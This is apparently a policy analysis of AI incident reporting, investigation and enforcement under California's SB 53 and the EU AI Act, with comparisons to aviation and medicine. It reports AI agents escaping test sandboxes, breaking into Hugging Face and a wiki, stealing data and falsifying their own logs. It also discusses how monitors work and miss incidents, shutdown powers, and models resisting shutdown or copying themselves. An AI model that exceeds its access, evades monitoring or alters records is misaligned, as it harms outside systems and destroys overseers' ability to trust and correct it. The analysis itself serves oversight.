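A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation can be. Let R be what a report costs the company in lawsuits, lost business and staff time, and D the damage if the incident comes out some other way. Let F be the fine for hiding it, and p the probability that it comes out. Reporting is cheaper than silence only if:

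R < p × (D + F)

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $20 million (R), being caught hiding it costs $20 million before any fine (D), and the chance of discovery is 10% (p). The fine has to exceed $180 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. If legal protection halves the cost of reporting, a fine above $80 million is enough. If the chance of discovery rises to 50% instead, the fine only has to exceed $20 million. With both changes, almost any fine is enough. SB 53's penalties stop at $1 million per violation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California therefore depends heavily on protecting companies that report and raising the chance that unreported incidents are discovered.

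Companies don't always reason this way. OpenAI reported the wiki takeover to the EU although it may not have had to. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and notes that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and liability as top reasons for not reporting. A company that expects lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

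### Legal protection for reports

Confidentiality is the easiest protection to offer those who report. California exempts incident reports, employees' reports and companies' summaries of internal risks from its public-records law. Before officials pass a report to another part of government, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or to the developer's cybersecurity. But secrecy also protects the agency. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and outsiders who never see the reports cannot tell whether anyone acted on them.

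An exemption from public-records law does not keep a report out of court. SB 53's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, has no rule against using a report in a lawsuit, so a plaintiff could presumably ask a judge to order the developer to hand it over. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery, though the effect on actual reporting may be smaller.

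A rule that bars the use of incident reports in court can hurt people injured in an incident, because the report may be the clearest account of what happened. A company could also put damaging facts into a report to try to keep them out of court. Legislators can limit both problems by protecting only the report and leaving the logs, emails and test results behind it open to discovery.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects companies only modestly, because a plaintiff mainly needs the facts in the report. The rule probably helps most inside the company, where a lawyer might otherwise hold up a report until engineers are certain of the cause.

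*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, suggests going further with a safe harbor. A company that reported promptly and openly would escape punitive enforcement unless it had committed willful negligence or misconduct. This risks letting merely careless companies escape too. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

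### Evidence from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Writers on AI policy often recommend the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines, but it had NASA, which has no power over them, run the system. The system began in 1975 and had received more than two million reports by 2023. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use a report in enforcement, with certain exceptions. According to Gailmard and colleagues, reporting protects pilots from civil liability and from suspension of their flying certificates, so they have a personal reason to report mistakes.

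These numbers don't show how much of the reporting is due to the immunity, because nobody has compared pilots who had it with similar pilots who did not. Railroads provide a rough comparison. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral host were evidently not enough. Wei and Heim attribute part of the aviation system's success to the FAA's early involvement of the industry in its design.

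Mandatory reporting gets more companies to file. One analysis estimated that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires it. But the number of reports doesn't show how many failures go unreported. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. Manufacturers can report only the failures they hear about, and Congress later extended the duty to hospitals. Under-reporting also persists when the people who see the harm are required to report it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions.

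Companies also exploit vague rules. When the US road-safety regulator did not specify which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for faults it had said were unrelated to safety.

The best evidence that a duty to report can change behavior comes from American data-breach laws. A 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had stolen the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Complaints measure harm only indirectly, but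 these results suggest that a small gap in a definition can have a large effect.

### What carries over to AI

Both groups of researchers favor combining a mandatory system with a voluntary one, and this advice suits AI well. The mandatory system should start with a narrow, clear list of severe events. The voluntary system should collect the rest, which make up most incidents in other fields. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

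Confidentiality is harder to provide. Thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a runway mistake, but only a handful of companies could have reported an escaped frontier model, and perhaps a dozen people at the company would know the details. The technical facts that explain an incident may also be the ones that developers most want to keep from competitors. Labor unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

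The choice of host matters for the same reason. Like NASA, CAISI cannot fine anyone, but it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls on Anthropic. A closer equivalent of NASA would be a technical body with no role in licensing, export controls or government purchasing.

AI also has far more users than aviation has pilots, and those users see harms that developers don't. Wei and Heim compare AI to farm pesticides, for which American officials gather reports from farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and state governments. Someone harmed by an AI agent might complain first to a bank or a clinic, so those institutions need a way to pass on the complaint. Some developers give users no direct way to report harm.

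Experts disagree about what causes AI incidents, as OpenAI and METR did about the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how official forms deal with causes. The European Commission first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD's form has categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error from the start. The Commission's approach seems better for now, because a company that has to pick a category in the first week will often guess, and later statistics will include the guess.

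Officials also need to know how much each developer uses its models. A developer with 10 incidents in a million agent runs has a rate 500 times as high as one with 20 incidents in a billion, but it looks better if officials see only the totals. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will also report more incidents than one that barely looks, so ranking developers by number of reports would penalize the more thorough one.

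### Whistleblowers, victims and outside researchers

Hidden incidents are more likely to come out when there are sources that do not depend on the company, and employees are the best placed to report them. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities, with reasonable cause, that a developer has broken the law, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident. It also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents when they warn of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. LawAI thinks this second group probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, though a court may have to decide.

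Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and share disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the disclosure.

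The protection has large gaps. It does not cover contractors, who often do red teaming, or outside evaluators. The state can fine a large developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the law defines large developers as companies with revenue above $500 million. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the stronger deterrent, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

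SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also weakens its whistleblower rules, which give little reassurance to someone deciding whether to risk a career by reporting. To be protected, an employee who told the state about the Hugging Face attack, which California considered not reportable, would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken the law. An employee with the broader protection could instead have shown a danger that met the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

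The state also needs staff who can judge what a whistleblower tells them. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

In Europe, the AI Office runs an anonymous whistleblower tool with a secure inbox. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that officials can ask follow-up questions through the inbox without learning who the person is. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, because a first report about a complicated system rarely contains everything an investigator needs. Contractors can also use the tool. The table compares it with the other channels.

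| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's internal channel under SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes | Leaves out contractors |
| Cal OES | Developers and the public | The law does not say | Officials need not review reports from the public |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Not meant for victims |
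| AI Office complaints tool | Any person or organization | No | Leaves out the duties of general-purpose model providers |
| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | No | Leaves out everyone else the model harms |

The moderator of DseWiki would have had no suitable European channel for reporting the incident. They did not work with OpenAI or build anything on its models, and the general complaints tool excludes the duties that apply to OpenAI as a model provider. The moderator could still have written to the AI Office, but the Office should open a form for anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered or damaged.

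Victims often can't tell that an AI system was involved, and the developer may not see what its agents do to others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes tools that would let both people and agents file incident reports, with filters for spurious ones. An agent's report could be a useful lead, but officials would need to check it against records the agent could not alter.

Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so outside researchers who look for flaws risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor for independent evaluation. The researchers who found the wiki edits could work from public pages, but reproducing the behavior would have required access to the models.

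Public databases collect incidents that are already public. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor scans reputable news media. Wei and Heim think these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that companies and governments contribute too little. Eight of the nine industries they studied also have other reporting systems. A regulator can still use the databases to check official reports. If a serious incident appears in the news but not in those reports, the regulator can ask the company why.

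### The duty to monitor

A company can report only the incidents it notices, and SB 53's reporting section does not require it to look for them. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. Providers must track and document relevant information before anything goes wrong because, as act legal explains, the early signs of an incident are often lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. The Code also requires monitoring after release, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that nobody has yet validated a method for this, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company's monitoring was inadequate.

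Developers usually monitor in layers. Fast automated classifiers screen requests and replies in real time, slower ones recheck what the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study covered cloud service failures in general, so the share could be quite different for agents that break out of tests. The finding is still a good reason to pair automated monitoring with a channel for complaints.

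More sensitive monitors also produce more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic searched in July would have given staff about 1,400 false alarms to check. A duty to monitor is therefore of little use unless the company has enough people to read the alerts.

The law should also set how long companies must keep their logs. Anthropic found its April intrusion only in late July, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days might never have discovered it. Keeping logs for a year would be safer, but longer storage increases the risk to users' privacy, since logs can contain their conversations and attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring long storage only for logs of test runs and internal agents, which should contain few customers' data.

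On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Its proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

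The proposal would close an important gap, because the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. But the definition is narrow. It would cover that attack and the theft of data by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but probably not the takeover of a wiki that anyone could read and edit. It would not cover an agent that compromised only its own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents also did in July. Even with a duty to monitor, developers could watch an attack happen and have no duty to tell the state unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident.

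OpenAI may also gain from the rule. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, thought smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. This is a reason to scale the duty to the number and abilities of the agents a company runs, but not to drop it, because a small company's agent can also break into a hospital.

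### Confidentiality and the public's claim to know

The public has a strong claim to know about serious incidents, because customers need to decide whether to trust a product and outsiders often notice what officials miss. Researchers have used the Food and Drug Administration's public database to find early signs of drug interactions. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators, identified some harmful drug reactions faster than the agency did alone. In AI, OpenAI's public disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own logs.

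Governments have options between complete secrecy and immediate publication. The case for confidentiality is that publicity gives people more to lose by reporting and can show attackers how to repeat an incident. But all 11 American reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed gave the public some access. Even the aviation system publishes reports once NASA has removed the names.

California's compromise, a yearly summary without names, will give the public little information, and that information will be late. An incident that Cal OES reviews in January 2027 may not appear in the summary until January 2028, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

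Delayed publication would work better. Under a similar practice called coordinated disclosure, security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A reporting law could require officials to publish each mandatory report, with the company's name, once the victims are safe or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Officials could remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. They could extend the delay if someone else's software still had an unfixed flaw, but they would have to state the reason and set a new date.

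Voluntary reports need more protection than mandatory ones, because people can stop sending them. For near misses and reports from individual employees, officials could publish the lesson within a few weeks without naming the person or the company. This would give developers a reason to describe serious incidents as near misses, so officials would need the power to reclassify reports and see the logs behind them.

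## Investigating incidents and enforcing the duty to report

An incident report records what a company believed had happened, usually a few days after the event. To check it, or to find out whether a company that filed no report should have, officials need evidence that the company holds. They also have to decide whether to use that evidence to penalize companies or only to prevent further accidents, because engineers will be less open with investigators who may fine their employer.

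### Securing the evidence

In the tests behind the DseWiki takeover, OpenAI's system was designed to destroy each agent's sandbox after a handful of questions, which erased some of the evidence. A duty to preserve evidence should therefore begin as soon as anyone at the company suspects an incident, without waiting for an official order. It should cover the agents' transcripts, the network logs, and the exact version of the model and its tools. Staff messages and monitoring alerts are just as important because they show who knew about the problem and when. The company should copy all of this to storage that its agents cannot alter, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own records.

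The copies may have to last for years. Under the EU regulation of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission can fine a developer up to five years after the conduct. If the conduct continued or recurred, the five years start when it ended. A company that deletes its logs after 12 months could destroy evidence of a violation four years before the Commission can no longer fine it.

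Investigators usually begin with written questions, which need to be specific to get useful answers. "Describe any recent safety incidents" lets the company decide what counts as an incident. It is better to ask how many times an agent used an outside computer without permission between two dates, which logs the company searched, and what it could not search. Without the details of the search, investigators cannot tell whether a company that truthfully reports finding nothing

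 looked thoroughly.

Documents rarely show why somebody ignored a warning, so investigators also need to interview staff. They should do this before colleagues have compared their recollections and without the company's lawyers in the room, though employees should be able to bring their own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can compel executives to testify. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models let the European Commission demand documents, information and access to a model, but don't expressly let it compel interviews.

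### Finding causes and assigning blame

In American transport, separate agencies investigate accidents and enforce safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and major rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The board can subpoena evidence. It lets engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts, but excludes lawyers and insurers. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence.

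An AI investigator with these powers could have gone further than METR did at OpenAI. It could have set its own scope, so OpenAI could not have excluded the question of why the company took more than a week to notice the attack. It also would not have needed to worry, as METR's staff did, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

A separate investigator can also criticize the regulator. Suppose the AI Office reviews a developer's safety framework without objecting, and the developer's agents later hack into a hospital's computer systems. If the Office investigates, it has to judge its own review. The NTSB has often criticized the FAA's oversight, which the FAA would have found hard to do itself.

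The NTSB approach has two weaknesses for AI. The board's recommendations matter largely because the FAA can make them compulsory, and no US agency has that power over frontier developers. Major crash investigations also often take a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. An AI investigator would need to publish interim findings within about a month. METR's report came out 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, so this is feasible for a small team with good access.

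A regulator that both investigates and punishes can act sooner on what it finds, and a country with little money may prefer to build one agency instead of two. But companies will have their lawyers check every answer they give it. Separate investigation and enforcement agencies that share some of the evidence would probably work better. Both would get the logs and documents, but the investigator would not pass on what employees told it unless they had lied. The enforcement agency would do its own interviews. Some people would have to answer the same questions twice, but that seems reasonable in exchange for frank answers.

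### The first European case

The AI Office is conducting the first investigation under the AI Act's rules for frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's intrusions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

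On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, but may wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The likely legal ground is Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could therefore argue that the companies should have foreseen the risks, without having to argue that a break-in during a test counts as putting a model on the market.

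OpenAI and Anthropic still have good arguments. The intrusions happened before August 2, when the Commission's power to fine began, so the companies could argue that it cannot punish them for that conduct. The research exemption may also cover the unreleased models. But it may help OpenAI less than it seems to, because the models in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 as well as an unreleased one, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes. OpenAI had begun supplying GPT-5.6 to selected partners two weeks before the attack. A court would have to decide whether such a small preview counts as placing a model on the EU market.

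A fine would take time under formal proceedings, because the European Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. In an emergency, it can order interim measures before proceedings begin.

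The Office may find carrying out investigations harder than applying the law. Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. They now have to examine two of the world's most technically advanced companies while supervising the rest. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, so every step will also strain relations with the United States.

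### Suing under general law

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. The second is public nuisance, an old legal ground for stopping conduct that endangers a whole community. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Neither claim rests on SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.

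Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says the company still has not answered its "detailed questions", so the full extent of the problem is unknown. A lawsuit helps because a court can order a defendant to produce documents and make witnesses available.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to use secure test environments, improve its monitoring, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each of the two named defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If a million people saw a misleading statement and the court counted each viewer as a violation, each defendant would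 owe $2.5 billion. Either way, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more for safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the industry, since Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also cited incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. But his reply is a weak answer to the specific allegation, described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape while assuring the public that it kept constant watch.

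Other officials are also relying on general law. In mid-October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the legal ground as potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

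Even if SB 53's definition of an incident had covered the Hugging Face attack, California would still have had to sue under general law to seek a penalty for the attack itself. SB 53 punishes a developer for failing to report an incident. OpenAI disclosed the attack two days after discovering it, and a report made that quickly would have met the 15-day deadline.

General law covers the attack itself, so a company cannot assume that an event below the reporting threshold carries no legal risk. However, enforcement comes late. Bonta filed the suit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure and would not have filed it without that disclosure, because prosecutors cannot use unfair-competition law against an intrusion they don't know about. Other developers will also have to wait, perhaps for years, for a ruling on what standard of testing the law requires.

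The suit may also make companies less candid. The figure of 80 lost agents came from OpenAI, and Bonta now uses it to argue that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. A legal claim based on misleading safety statements also gives companies a reason to say less about safety. These problems don't mean the state was wrong to sue, but a separate reporting duty, with some protection for the reports, would let officials learn about such events without having to build a case from what the company volunteers.

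### What silence costs

Each law sets its maximum fine differently. The right-hand column shows what a single violation could cost a company with an annual turnover of $30 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of a $30 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.003% |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.003% to 0.01% |
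| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.003% to 0.01% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

New York's bill originally proposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat ones, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. Even those fines would have been small for the largest developers. The EU's €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

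Suppose a developer with a turnover of $30 billion hides one serious incident, and there is a 20% chance that the authorities find out. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the maximum:

- Under SB 53: 20% × $1 million = $200,000
- Under the AI Act: 20% × 3% × $30 billion = $180 million

The company takes in $200,000 about every three and a half minutes. Even perfect detection would hardly strengthen deterrence in California, because the expected fine would be only $1 million. In the EU, each percentage point increase in the chance of detection adds $9 million to the expected fine, so spending on investigators and whistleblower channels makes the law a much stronger deterrent.

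These figures are based on maximum fines, but a regulator's first fine is rarely the maximum. They also depend on the law clearly applying. If a court had an even chance of accepting the research exemption, the EU figure would fall to $90 million. Nor do the figures account for delay. A fine that arrives five years later worries executives less, since some of them will have left.

Other omissions make hiding an incident look less risky than it is. A company that hides one can face lawsuits, lose customers and be ordered by a court to change how it works. OpenAI may face these consequences even though it did disclose. The risk also grows with each incident a company hides. If it hides ten, each with an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Investigators who find one will look for the others.

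The calculation also ignores what a report costs. If an honest report would cost the company $20 million, California's expected fine would barely affect the decision, while the EU's expected fine would be nine times that cost. Finally, the calculation leaves out the people who make these decisions. An engineer or lawyer who refuses to sign a false statement may matter more than any fine.

Fines also work badly when a company writes the rule it has to follow. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, and it believed this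 model lacked that autonomy. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company's reading of its own document was wrong. A fine for late reporting is easier to enforce, because the prosecutor mainly has to show when the company discovered the incident and when it reported it.

### California's November recommendations

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to propose changes to the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts and wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which came out two months later, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report recommends several measures that Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

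The changes to reporting address the most obvious faults in SB 53. Developers would have to report more kinds of safety incident, and the deadline for critical ones would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's September order had asked for "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to become reportable, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Because the new deadline is so short, the legislature should also require a fuller report later.

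The state would also set baseline standards for safety and security, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed auditors would do the testing and give the regulator their unredacted findings. The report suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assigning auditors would relieve much of that pressure. Funding a public computing service with a surcharge on auditors' fees is a less attractive idea, because it would make safety testing more expensive.

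Opponents of detailed standards argue that the technology changes too fast for them. For that reason, *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended mandatory transparency as the right starting point. Kohler, Madkour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but that delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The speed of change is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring outsiders to do the tests, because the state could update the standards without a new law. Newsom's own objection to SB 1047 in 2024, that it might restrict large developers at the expense of innovation, also applies to the new plan.

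The proposal that has drawn the most attention is an emergency shutdown power. Developers would be responsible for containing their own models, and the state could step in if a company could not or would not do so. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains the procedure:

1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
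2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger.
3. The order takes effect at once, and the developer can ask a court to suspend it.
4. Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. Cal OES investigates, identifies lessons and updates its safety guidance.

The last step would give California an investigator like those for transport accidents, but only for the rare events that lead to a shutdown. It would be more useful if Cal OES could open the same kind of investigation after any serious loss of control.

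A mistaken shutdown could harm people who rely on the model. A hospital that used it, for example, would lose access before a judge had heard the case. In June 2026, federal export controls led Anthropic to cut off all users of two models because of a capability that, according to the company, less capable models already had. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure helps limit the harm, since officials could stop one group of agents and leave the public product running.

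Shutdown also has technical limits. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable. Developers would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Officials would also need to know about an incident in time to stop it. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on July 19, a week after many of the agents' runs had ended, so a shutdown power would not have stopped it.

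The report's most ambitious proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input, if this work posed catastrophic risks. It would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The cap would be harder to implement than the disclosure rule because officials would have to distinguish an AI that helps a researcher write code from one that directs the research, and a developer's work may include every stage in between.

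None of this is law yet. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators do not return to Sacramento until December 7, which leaves them about two weeks. His successor, Xavier Becerra, supports both the reporting changes and the shutdown power. The federal government may resist, since it has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

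Two weeks is very little time to draft a power that could take a product away from millions of people. The reporting changes are simpler, and the shutdown power depends on them because officials cannot stop an agent they have not heard about. If the legislature can finish only one part in December, it should finish the reporting changes.
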